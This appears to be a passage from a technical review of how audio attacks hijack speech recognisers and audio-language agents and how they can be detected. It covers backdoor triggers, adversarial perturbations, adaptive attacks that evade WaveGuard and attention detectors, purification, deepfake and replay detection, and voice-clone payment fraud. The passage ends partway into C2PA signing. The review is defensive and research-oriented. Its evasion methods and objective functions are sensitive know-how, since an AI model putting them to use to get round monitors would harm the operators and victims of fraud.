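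The attack has limits. In a simpler test, where the recogniser replaced the whole transcript with a fixed phrase, the average success rate was 90.2 per cent for Dench but only 50 to 68 per cent for four other speakers. Restricting her recordings to telephone frequencies cut her rate to 53.2 per cent. Further training on clean speech nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper, where the attack then succeeded at most 2.3 per cent of the time for the two speakers tested. This training was less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, where the attack still succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time on average after training on one of the clean datasets.

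If the employee's agent used such a recogniser and the manager was the target, recording D could trigger an extra payment. D would still be a genuine recording of the manager, so even a perfect authenticity test should pass it. A filter on the transcript might flag the added request, but couldn't show that the manager never said it. Comparing the transcript with one from an independent recogniser would probably reveal the extra sentence.

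Background sounds can also serve as triggers. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used sounds from nature and daily life and achieved a success rate of nearly 100 per cent after altering 5 per cent of the training samples. To screen recordings for such a trigger, an operator would have to know which sound to look for, and would also turn away honest callers who had it in the background.

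## Detecting adversarial perturbations as anomalies

The perturbation in recording B consists of many tiny changes that work only in combination, so a small disturbance can break it. Ordinary speech is much less fragile, and a good recogniser can usually transcribe it over a poor phone line. A detector can therefore disturb a recording slightly, measure how much the system's output changes, and flag the recording if the change is larger than it would be for a harmless one.

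An early detector, from 2018, measured how much random noise it took to change a speech recogniser's output, and flagged recordings that needed very little as suspicious. As Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) note in *DistriBlock*, its designers tested it only on a system that recognised ten words, and it was slow because it ran the recogniser several times for each recording.

### Transform the recording and compare

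Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation g that removes some of its detail. The score is the difference between the two transcripts:

score = CER(C(x), C(g(x)))

C(x) is the recogniser's transcript of recording x. The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The detector flags a recording if its score is above a threshold t.

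In one example, a recogniser transcribed an attacked clip as "hey google". After software rounded the clip's samples, the recogniser returned "this is no place for you", which the speaker had said. The first transcript has 10 characters and the second has 24, so at least 14 edits separate them and the score is at least 14/24, or about 0.58. A harmless clip gave the same transcript before and after rounding, for a score of 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag only the attacked clip.

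Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Resampling reduces the recording to 6,000 samples a second and then restores the original rate. Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels, and filtering weakens the highest and lowest frequencies. Mel reconstruction keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands and builds a new waveform from that. Linear predictive coding describes each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20, plus a remainder e(n):

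x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights describe how the speaker's vocal tract filters sound. To rebuild the speech, the software keeps the weights and replaces the remainder with random noise. The rebuilt audio still contains the speech sounds but loses much of the waveform's fine detail.

The strength of a transformation matters. A mild one may leave the perturbation working, while a severe one changes the transcripts of harmless recordings too. At the best settings, all five separated attacks from harmless clips very well. Hussain and colleagues then played the part of an adaptive attacker looking for a perturbation δ that survives the transformation:

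minimise c·‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, r) + L(g(x + δ), r)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second is the usual loss for the target phrase r, and the third makes the recogniser return the same phrase after the transformation. Rounding changes values in sudden steps, which makes it difficult to calculate which way to move each sample. The attacker therefore ignores rounding in that calculation but applies it when testing a recording.

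The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for the original attacks and the adaptive one, which could change each sample by at most 500. Against an undefended recogniser, the largest change the attack needed averaged only 81.

| Transformation | AUC, original attacks | AUC, adaptive attack | Largest sample change in adaptive attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
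| Quantisation | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Filtering | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Mel reconstruction | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.97 | 500 |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.94 | 500 |

The first three transformations failed completely. An area below 0.5 means the attacked clips tended to change less than the harmless ones, because the attacker had deliberately made the two transcripts agree. The filter barely increased the size of the perturbation.

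The last two held up much better. To defeat them, the attacker had to change samples by as much as 2,461 and 2,167 on average, which makes a clearly audible noise. That protects someone who listens to the recording, but nobody may be listening when an agent fetches and processes clips automatically. The detector also needs a second transcript for every recording. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, Mel reconstruction took another 0.57 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds for one of the recognisers.

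### Compare part of a transcript with the whole

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that cuts the recording instead of transforming it. The detector transcribes the first part, often the first half, and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech. A perturbation computed for the whole recording may not produce the first half of the attacker's phrase when the recogniser receives only the first half of the audio.

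The detector scored each clip by the word error rate between the two transcripts and reached areas under the curve of 0.930 and 0.936 on two collections of short clips. Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks and concluded that their method resisted them.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed this conclusion was wrong. The researchers had noticed one of the original adaptive attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise it could add. An attack with no limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the speech, so they suspected a mistake in the test.

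A similar attack made the recogniser return the right part of the target phrase for the first quarter, half and three-quarters of the clip, all at once. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, even when the detector chose the cutting point at random. Evading the detector required only a slightly larger change to the audio, with the median largest change to a sample rising from 41 to 46.

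The method also doesn't transfer easily to audio-language models. A model's summary of the first half of a podcast may look nothing like the first half of its summary of the whole episode.

### Compare several recognisers

In multiversion programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and engineers compare the results to find errors that affect only one version. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies this idea to speech recognition. An operator can send a recording to two or more different recognisers and calculate the error rate between their transcripts. If the attacker computed the perturbation for one of them, the others will probably return something closer to what the speaker said.

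How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who has all the recognisers can add a loss term for each one and search for a perturbation that fools them all. This has worked on images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks on three defences that combine several image classifiers. One defence had a published accuracy of 57 per cent under attack, which the new attacks reduced to less than 5 per cent. They reduced another's accuracy from 48 per cent to zero. For the third, the researchers averaged the outputs of its three models and attacked the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5 per cent.

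Those systems combined several outputs into one answer, whereas a detector can reject a recording when the recognisers disagree. The researchers leave open whether rejecting recordings would make such a system more robust. It would cause some false alarms, because recognisers often disagree about names, strong accents and noisy speech.

The comparison should be most useful against an attacker who doesn't know which second recogniser the operator uses. Chen and colleagues found with AudioHijack that attack clips don't transfer well between unrelated models. An operator would still have to decide what to compare, since two models can summarise the same podcast equally well in different words.

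### Measure the recogniser's uncertainty

A recogniser usually works through the sound in short steps and assigns a probability to every possible token at each step. Pizarro and colleagues suspected that an attack would make these probabilities less decisive. One of their measures is the entropy of the probabilities p(i), which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest:

H = −Σ p(i) × ln p(i)

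If four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 1.28. The detector also measures how much the probabilities change from one step to the next, because ordinary speech usually changes gradually at this scale.

The detector summarises these values as a single score for the recording, such as their average. In its simplest form, it fits a bell curve to the scores of harmless recordings and flags any new score that is very unlikely under that curve. An operator can therefore set the threshold without examples of attacks, and the recogniser has to run only once.

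Pizarro and colleagues tested seven versions of three speech recogniser designs, in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, using clips of at most five seconds. The average area under the curve was 0.99 for distinguishing attacks from clean speech and 0.97 for distinguishing them from noisy speech.

Their adaptive attack added a penalty that pulled the score towards the average for harmless recordings. It still produced the target phrases almost perfectly, but it added much more noise. For one common attack, the average signal-to-noise ratio had been between 15 and 32 decibels, depending on the recogniser. The adaptive version lowered it to between −12 and 4 decibels, so in some cases the perturbation was louder than the speech.

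This is a better result than the one for temporal dependency, because attacks that evade the detector are much easier to hear. The added noise might also fail an ordinary signal check. However, Pizarro and colleagues designed both the detector and the attack on it, and the history of temporal dependency shows that outside researchers sometimes find a quieter attack that evades a detector.

### Logits and attention in audio-language models

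These detectors were built for speech recognisers, whose correct output is a transcript. Chen and colleagues adapted some of them to audio-language models and tested them on AudioHijack. They compared logits instead of transcripts because the models may answer in many ways. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and it is then converted into a probability.

To compare the probabilities before and after a disturbance, p and q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

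score = Σ p(i) ln[p(i) ÷ q(i)] + Σ q(i) ln[q(i) ÷ p(i)]

If there are only two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12 gives a score of about 0.004, while changing them to 0.60 and 0.40 gives about 0.54.

Chen and colleagues tested four of the WaveGuard transformations with this score (quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding), and all four had an area under the curve below 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. They think the transformations failed to remove a perturbation shaped like room echo, and that the logits were too unstable to be a good signal. They did not test Mel reconstruction, which might have done better because it had resisted the adaptive attack best in the original tests.

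Chen and colleagues had more success with masking, in which the detector hides some of the audio tokens and measures how the logits change. The area under the curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and the equal error rate from 0.21 to 0.36, with better results when fewer tokens were hidden. They explain that the models are overconfident about the attacked audio, which weakens the effect of masking. The same overconfidence could defeat detectors that look for uncertainty, such as DistriBlock.

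Their most successful detector looks at the model's attention while it generates a reply. For every layer of the model, and for each of the attention heads that work in parallel within it, the detector subtracts the attention on the user's instruction from the attention on the audio:

D = W(audio) − W(instruction)

This gives a long list of differences for each recording. A standard statistical method condenses the list to a few numbers, which a simple classifier uses to separate attacks from harmless recordings. The classifier had a precision of 0.98 and a recall (true positive rate) of 0.93.

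AudioHijack is vulnerable to this check because it is designed to draw attention to the clip. An attacker who knows about the detector can lower the minimum amount of attention the attack aims for. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 0.015 to 0.01, the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 0.10.

The change helps the attacker overall, even if it makes the attack work less often. Suppose the attack worked 90 per cent of the time before the change and 80 per cent afterwards, and that detection is independent of success. The share of attempts that both work and escape detection would rise from about 6 per cent to about 25 per cent.

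A more determined attacker could probably do better, because lowering the minimum only weakens the signal the detector uses. Pizarro and colleagues went further in their own test by including the detector's score in the attacker's calculation. Chen and colleagues reported no equivalent attack on the attention detector and no adaptive attack on masking.

Both masking and attention require access to the model's internal workings. A company that runs its own copy can inspect them, but one that uses a commercial model through an API often gets only the finished reply.

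### When attacks are rare

Even the unadapted results look much less useful when nearly all recordings are harmless. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 recordings, one of which is an attack, and uses the masking detector at its best equal error rate, 0.21. It has a 79 per cent chance of catching the attack, so on average it catches 0.79 attacks. It also flags 21 per cent of the 9,999 harmless recordings, or about 2,100. About one alarm in 2,660 is real:

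(0.79 + 2,099.79) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 2,660

The attention detector needs an extra step, because precision depends on the mixture of recordings in the test. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of their test recordings were attacks. If half were, the false positive rate follows from the precision and recall:

false positive rate = 0.93 × (1 − 0.98) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.019

On the same assumption, the false positive rate against the adaptive attacker was about 0.077. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 recordings.

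| Detector | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, best setting | 79% | 2,100 | 1 in 2,660 |
| Masking, worst setting | 64% | 3,600 | 1 in 5,625 |
| Attention | 93% | 190 | 1 in 205 |
| Attention, adaptive attacker | 69% | 767 | 1 in 1,112 |

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed balance of the test set. If only one test recording in ten had been an attack, the same precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of about 0.002, and one alarm in 24 would be real.

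Hussain and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that a recogniser used by the public needs a detector with an extremely low false positive rate. For half of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 93 per cent of attacks could flag only about one harmless recording in 10,750. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. WaveGuard caught nearly all examples of some attacks without any false alarms, but the test used only 100 harmless recordings. A detector that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless recordings would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in a test that size.

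It helps to limit the check to recordings from strangers, or to requests that need a tool, because attacks should be more common in those groups.

### Repair instead of flagging

Refusing every flagged recording isn't practical when there are thousands of false alarms. Purification instead alters every recording before it reaches the model. If the alteration breaks the perturbation, the attack fails without having to be detected.

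The simplest methods add random noise or compress the file. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) lists several studies that proposed MP3 compression. Feng and colleagues describe three later defences for audio-language models. Two add random noise, and the third adds a computed signal to certain frequency bands to activate the model's safety behaviour.

In 2018, Yang and colleagues tested several simple repairs to audio. One attack on a system that recognised single-word commands succeeded 84 per cent of the time without a defence and between 2.1 and 8.2 per cent of the time after a repair. The repairs could also make harmless speech harder to recognise. On one collection of clips, halving the sampling rate and then restoring it almost quadrupled the recogniser's word error rate, while rounding each sample to a multiple of 256 raised it by only 13 per cent. Yang and colleagues also found that an attacker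 who took the repairs into account could get past them.

Newer purifiers use a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise in small steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains that the usual method is to add noise to the recording and then have the model remove it. The perturbation in recording B has an RMS of 116. Added noise with an RMS of 500 would mask it, while the speech, at 3,277, would still be about 16 decibels louder than the noise. The model then estimates the clean speech, ideally leaving out both the added noise and the perturbation.

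Adding too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, but adding too much obscures the words, so the model may reconstruct them incorrectly. One method therefore estimates a suitable level for each recording. Another adds no noise and starts from the suspicious recording itself, which gives better sound but takes longer and requires a large collection of attacked audio for training.

Pizarro and colleagues noted in 2023 that this kind of purification had been limited to small vocabularies, needed a lot of computing power and made recognisers less accurate on harmless speech. The vocabulary limit has since eased somewhat. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), AudioPure worked on single-word commands, while the later WavePurifier handles longer speech.

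A purifier for speech recognition is designed to preserve the words, but it may also remove the faint traces of voice-generation software that synthetic-voice detectors rely on, as *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* warns. If the agent cleaned voicemail C first, the clone could become harder to detect, so an operator who uses both methods should keep the original recording for the voice check.

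An attacker can use purification too. Some people add protective perturbations to their recordings to disrupt voice-cloning software, and *De-AntiFake* (2025) examines whether purification can remove them. Most existing purifiers preserve only coarse features of the speech, which distorts how the cloning software represents the voice. A purifier that preserved more detail would help an attacker prepare recording C from protected speech.

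*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repairs the model's internal activity instead of the recording. It finds the artificial neurons most sensitive to attacks and replaces their activations, the values they produce as the model processes an input, or sets them to zero. Djanibekov and colleagues report that this improved robustness by up to 99 per cent against noise that jailbreaks speech models, with little effect on ordinary use and no retraining. Their abstract mentions no adaptive attacker, so the figure is best read as a result against existing attacks.

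An adaptive attacker includes the purifier in the calculations used to create the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an image-recognition defence that compressed each picture and rebuilt it before classification. The researchers included both steps in their attack, which then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 in earlier work against a model with no defence. Diffusion models make this calculation slower and add different noise each time. But an attacker can average over many random draws, much as the designers of the noises that survived playback through the air allowed for random time shifts. The researchers also observe that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't depend on it in a principled way.

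### Recordings B, C and D

Recording B contains the kind of perturbation these methods are designed to detect. If it came from AudioHijack, the WaveGuard transformations in Chen and colleagues' test would probably miss it. The attention detector would have roughly a 93 per cent chance of catching it, or 69 per cent if the attacker had made the perturbation draw less of the model's attention. A purifier might also remove the perturbation. The agent would then summarise the podcast as the employee asked, and the attack would fail without raising an alarm.

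Recording C has no adversarial perturbation, so a recogniser should return the same words before and after mild filtering or rounding, and a second recogniser should return those words too. The agent should also attend to the audio normally, because the request is in plain speech, which the agent is meant to process. If a purifier works as intended, the cleaned recording will still contain the request for payment to the new bank account.

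A detector is more likely to flag the real manager. D is already noisy and limited in bandwidth, so a further disturbance could easily change a few words of the transcript. When Pizarro and colleagues added noise to harmless speech, the word error rate of one English recogniser rose from 3.1 to 11.9 per cent. A detector tuned on studio recordings could therefore flag D and accept the clone.

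## Detecting synthetic and replayed voices

Recording C contains no perturbation, so to stop it an operator has to examine the voice. A speaker verifier tests whether the voice resembles the manager's. A synthetic-speech detector tests whether software produced it, and a replay detector tests whether the sound came from a loudspeaker instead of a person speaking live. The results can differ. If someone records the manager and plays the recording into a phone, the voice is the manager's and no software generated it, but nobody is speaking live.

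### Comparing a voice with a sample

A speaker verifier needs an earlier recording of the manager. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for recordings of the same person. As *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) explains, software usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

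similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

With only two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The verifier accepts the voice if the similarity is above a threshold.

Speaker verifiers compare voice embeddings, which works well for telling people apart. But according to *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026), developers of cloning software usually judge how closely a clone matches its target by the cosine similarity of the two voices' embeddings. A clone that does well on its developer's own test will therefore tend to pass a verifier too.

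Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often a speaker verifier accepts cloned voices. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of real speech from each person. Their verifier used a threshold meant to accept only one in 10,000 human impostors, but it accepted 43.1 per cent of the clones from one program, 56.2 per cent from another and 82.7 per cent from the third.

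An attacker can clone a voice without retraining the speech generator. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts only the settings that control the generator's voice. A verifier with an equal error rate of 1.0 per cent on real speakers accepted 51.7 per cent of the resulting imitations, compared with 1.4 per cent of the standard voices the method started from. The researchers tested only one generator, so the rate may be different for others.

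### Looking for traces of software

A synthetic-speech detector doesn't need a sample of the manager's voice. Older detectors measure the energy in different frequency bands and pass the results to a classifier. Most of the best recent ones start with a large network that has learned general patterns from unlabelled speech, such as XLS-R, which was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. A smaller network, trained on labelled real and synthetic speech, then converts the large network's output into a score.

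A detector can use traces left by a vocoder, the final stage of many speech generators, which builds a waveform from a compact description of the sound. A vocoder can leave small breaks in phase (the timing of the waves at each frequency) or distort the resonances of the vocal tract. But compression may remove traces at high frequencies, and echo can blur fine details of timing.

Detectors can also learn patterns unrelated to synthesis. If the fake clips in a training set have unusual silences, a detector may learn to recognise the silences. Some tests therefore remove the parts without speech, as *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes. Some datasets contain fakes that are noisier than the real clips, so a detector can learn to treat any poor recording as fake.

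### The ASVspoof challenge

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams submit detectors for the organisers to compare. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which 53 teams entered. The main test contained about 139,000 real and 542,000 fake clips from 737 speakers. It used 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training set the organisers supplied. Seven of them included adversarial changes meant to mislead a detector or a verifier.

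In one part of the challenge, teams could train only on the supplied data. MaryTTS, an old system that joins short pieces of recorded speech, was the hardest attack to detect in that part. Its audio may have contained few of the patterns that detectors learn from modern vocoders. In the other part, teams could also use networks trained on outside speech, and MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks to detect.

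Compression made detection harder. Clips that had passed through Encodec, a neural-network codec, were the hardest to classify, followed by clips compressed to telephone bandwidth. The detectors that used outside speech again did much better.

Wang and colleagues also found a problem that the equal error rate does not show. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which recordings are attacks. The organisers set theirs at −ln 1.90, or about −0.64, based on how serious they assumed each kind of error would be and how common they assumed attacks would be. This threshold suits scores that give the logarithm of how many times more likely the sound is if the speech is real than if it is fake. But the detector that best separated real from fake produced scores between 0 and 1, so every clip scored above −0.64 and passed. Converting each score y to ln[y ÷ (1 − y)] largely solved the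 problem, because the same threshold then corresponded to an original score of about 0.34.

### Scores on unfamiliar recordings

After the challenge, four of the five leading teams in the less restricted part ran their detectors on 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips from each of several collections. The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates among the four.

| Source of clips | Equal error rate |
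|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

New generators can't explain the whole increase, because the test attacks in ASVspoof 5 were also absent from its training set, and most of the other collections are older. The real speech also differed between collections. ASVspoof 5 used audiobook readings, so a detector trained on it could learn how those recordings sound and do worse on other speech.

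Hong and colleagues tested the effect of new generators more directly. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on clones from the three programs used in its training. The rate was 24.84 per cent on a test set that included speech from eight other generators. That set had only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

Fakes already in circulation are also hard to detect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available audio detectors on fakes collected from the internet. Their area under the curve was on average 48 per cent lower than on the academic collections originally used to test them, and none scored above 0.58, which is only slightly better than guessing.

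Some newer results are much better. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that combines 14 collections. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.45 per cent across them for its own detector, and between 1.59 and 2.32 per cent for the next three. But developers can study a public test and choose training data that resembles it, so a blind test is more informative.

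Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *RADAR Challenge 2026*. They collected 50,000 real clips in six languages and dialects and made about 53,000 fakes with ten generators, including current products from OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Software then altered the real and fake clips at random. Half were compressed with MP3, Opus or AAC, a fifth had an echo added, and a tenth lost all sound outside the telephone band of 300 to 3,400 hertz. Others had music or sound effects in the background.

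The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10 per cent, and the fourth-placed team 9.05 per cent. A widely used detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an error rate of 42.6 per cent, close to guessing. Luong and colleagues haven't yet published separate results for telephone audio or for each generator. The best result is encouraging, but a detector with that error rate would still wrongly flag about one real recording in 20.

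### Why the gap appears

In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue that the combinations of conditions a detector has to handle multiply faster than anyone can collect training data. With 10 microphones, 5 kinds of room, 6 codecs and 20 generators, there are 6,000 combinations. A seventh codec adds another 1,000. Accents, languages and speaking styles multiply the total again, and an attacker needs only one combination that the detector handles badly.

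They also argue that newer generators no longer leave the traces that detectors learned from older ones. To test this, they regrouped a strong detector's results on more than 160 sets of synthetic speech released from 2019 to 2024. Errors were fairly low for sets from 2019 and 2021 and rose sharply for those from 2024. Meetings, interviews and social media clips were harder to classify than recordings of people reading aloud, which suggests that an operator who screens voicemail would also see more errors.

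The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Berisha and colleagues' view that the gap is permanent, because detectors improve considerably once their developers know what to train for. When Hong and colleagues added noise 10 decibels below the speech to their test clips, the equal error rate rose from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. After they added realistic noise to the training data as well, it fell to 2.55 per cent. But developers can't train a detector on the output of a generator that doesn't exist yet. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on several combinations of ASVspoof data. With the best combination, its equal error rate was still 12.65 per cent across 14 collections, and ranged from 1.55 to 25.88 per cent on individual collections.

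### Loudspeakers and live speech

In a replay attack, someone plays a recording into a microphone, so the sound has passed through an extra microphone, a loudspeaker and often a second room. A small loudspeaker weakens low frequencies, and a second room adds echo. A replay detector looks for such changes and, like a synthetic-speech detector, produces a score.

These traces are hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of rooms and phones. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that teams struggled to detect replays in real, varied spaces. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) reports that rooms absent from the training data remain one of the biggest problems.

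Replayed speech is easier to detect with several microphones because sound reaches each one at a slightly different time. *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025) notes that an attacker can't easily fake this spatial information. A smart speaker with several microphones can use it, but it isn't available to the employee's agent because a voicemail has only one channel.

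Replay can also hide synthetic speech. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played real and synthetic clips through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone and recorded them again. The equal error rate of their best synthetic-speech detector rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent. At a fixed threshold, it recognised every clip from one generator, XTTS v2, before re-recording but only 59.4 per cent afterwards. It still accepted nearly all the real speech.

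Müller and colleagues then added noise without re-recording, at 15 to 40 decibels below the speech, but it made little difference. The noise that caused many errors in Hong and colleagues' tests was louder, and the detectors were trained differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Müller and colleagues think re-recording removes traces the detector needs. Retraining it with the echoes of their own recording set-ups reduced the equal error rate to 11.0 per cent. This may overstate the benefit, because the test used the same set-ups.

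An attacker who sends a cloned voice directly over an internet call never plays it through a loudspeaker, so a replay detector should find nothing, even though no person is speaking.

### Asking a caller to perform a task

During a live call, an operator can ask the caller to do something that voice-cloning software does badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes an early version of this test, in which the caller has to perform a task within a time limit. Software then checks whether the caller performed the right task, whether the response sounds realistic and whether the voice is the same as before.

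Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 tasks with 100 people, who made 18,600 recordings. They used FreeVC, a program that changes one person's speech into another person's voice, to make 1.6 million fakes from these recordings. Their software gave each response a score M, which is higher when the response looks more suspicious:

M = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R ÷ 5)]

C is 1 if the software classifies the caller's task as done and 0 otherwise. W is the share of word information lost, and R is the predicted sound quality from 1 to 5. A fake that fails the task, loses 30 per cent of the word information and has a predicted quality of 3 scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.57.

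The table gives the area under the curve for some of the tasks. Other people listened to a sample of the original recordings and judged whether the speaker had done what was asked.

| Task | Area under the curve | Real speakers who did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Speak normally | 0.56 | Not applicable |
| Talk over instrumental music | 0.98 | 95.7% |
| Say foreign words | 0.97 | 99.0% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 0.97 | 86.9% |
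| Whisper | 0.92 | 94.9% |
| Hold the nose | 0.63 | 43.4% |
| Clap | 0.51 | 84.7% |

The ten best tasks averaged 0.887. The music task scored highest but is awkward on a mobile phone, because the caller needs a second device to play the music. An attacker could also convert only the speech and mix in the music afterwards, which might remove most of the distortion.

On a harder, balanced set of recordings, people judged 72.6 per cent correctly and the software 87.7 per cent. When people could see the software's verdict, their accuracy on the best tasks was 79.4 per cent, and it reached 84.5 per cent when the software also decided the cases they were unsure about. Mittal and colleagues still prefer to involve people, so that humans keep control over the decision.

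The scoring penalises honest callers who can't perform a task, because failing it adds 0.33 to M. For the ten best tasks, real recordings averaged 0.14 and fakes 0.40, so failure alone puts an honest caller closer to the average fake. Someone with severe dysarthria may be unable to whisper or pronounce foreign words clearly, and someone who speaks through a synthesiser may not be able to do either. An operator who uses these tasks needs another way to confirm who such callers are.

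The tasks also become outdated. Nine had appeared in earlier work on *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, and six of those no longer worked against FreeVC. Newer voice-conversion software may have defeated others since 2024.

### Synthetic speech from honest callers

Many people have good reasons to use a synthetic voice. Müller and colleagues mention people with speech impairments and studios that recreate the voices of established characters. Luong and colleagues add conversational agents. For example, a customer's AI assistant might phone a company to change a booking. Researchers also clone impaired speech to improve speech recognition for people with such impairments, as in *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026).

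The usual tests, such as ASVspoof and RADAR, count synthetic speech as fake whatever its purpose, so a detector that flags an assistive voice is scored as correct. An operator who blocks every flagged caller would shut out people who rely on these voices, and would do so more reliably with a more accurate detector. Watermarks on generated speech don't solve this, because they identify the software but don't show whether the caller is honest.

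Software can also process real speech before it reaches the detector. Wang and colleagues point out that a neural codec can leave traces similar to those of a vocoder, and that neural speech enhancement might too. A detector could misclassify a manager's real voice as synthetic because the manager uses an app to remove background noise. Wang and colleagues think researchers need to reconsider what counts as fake speech.

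A hostile recording can consist entirely of human speech, which a synthetic-speech detector is designed to accept. For example, a fraudster can imitate a manager, cut together pieces of real meetings, or leave a message in their own voice and claim to be a new supplier.

Berisha and colleagues recommend using a detector's score to prompt further checks, and advise against relying on it alone for payments or account recovery. Whether a synthetic voice is suspicious also depends on who the caller claims to be. A synthetic voice is consistent with a caller introduced as a customer's assistant, but the operator has good reason to check when the caller claims to be a manager who normally speaks without a synthesiser.

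### Results for the podcast and the voicemails

Suppose the employee's agent has a sample of the manager's voice but none of the podcast host's. The table shows what the three detectors would probably report.

| Recording | Speaker verifier | Synthetic-speech detector | Replay detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: perturbed podcast | Nothing to compare it with | Real speech | No loudspeaker |
| C: cloned manager | Often a match | Depends on the generator and the detector's training | No loudspeaker |
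| D: real manager | Match, perhaps with a lower score | Real speech, with some risk of a false alarm | No loudspeaker |

B passes because the host really spoke the words. The perturbation in B could affect a detector's score by accident, but none of these tests is designed to detect it.

For C, the attacker's choice of software matters most. A synthetic-speech detector like the one Hong and colleagues tested would probably catch a clone from a program whose output it had trained on, but might easily miss one from a newer program. The attacker could also play the clone through a loudspeaker and record it again to hide the traces of synthesis, though this would add traces of replay that the replay detector could find.

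Recording D has background noise and telephone bandwidth, both of which can make real and synthetic speech harder to tell apart. A detector trained on such recordings should usually accept D, but one trained only on clean speech might not. The replay detector can't catch a stranger who resends a copy of D, because copying a file doesn't involve playing it through a loudspeaker.

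## Proving where a recording came from: signatures, watermarks and caller authentication

Provenance is verifiable information about who or what made a recording and what happened to it afterwards. Operators can use it to check who vouches for a recording, whereas voice detectors look for something wrong in the sound. Imitating a manager's voice perfectly doesn't let an attacker sign a recording with the manager's key. But someone has to issue and protect these keys, and most recordings arrive without a signature.

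### Signing a recording

The main open standard for signing media is *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose the manager records a 12-second message in an app that follows this standard. The app first computes a hash, a short value derived from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

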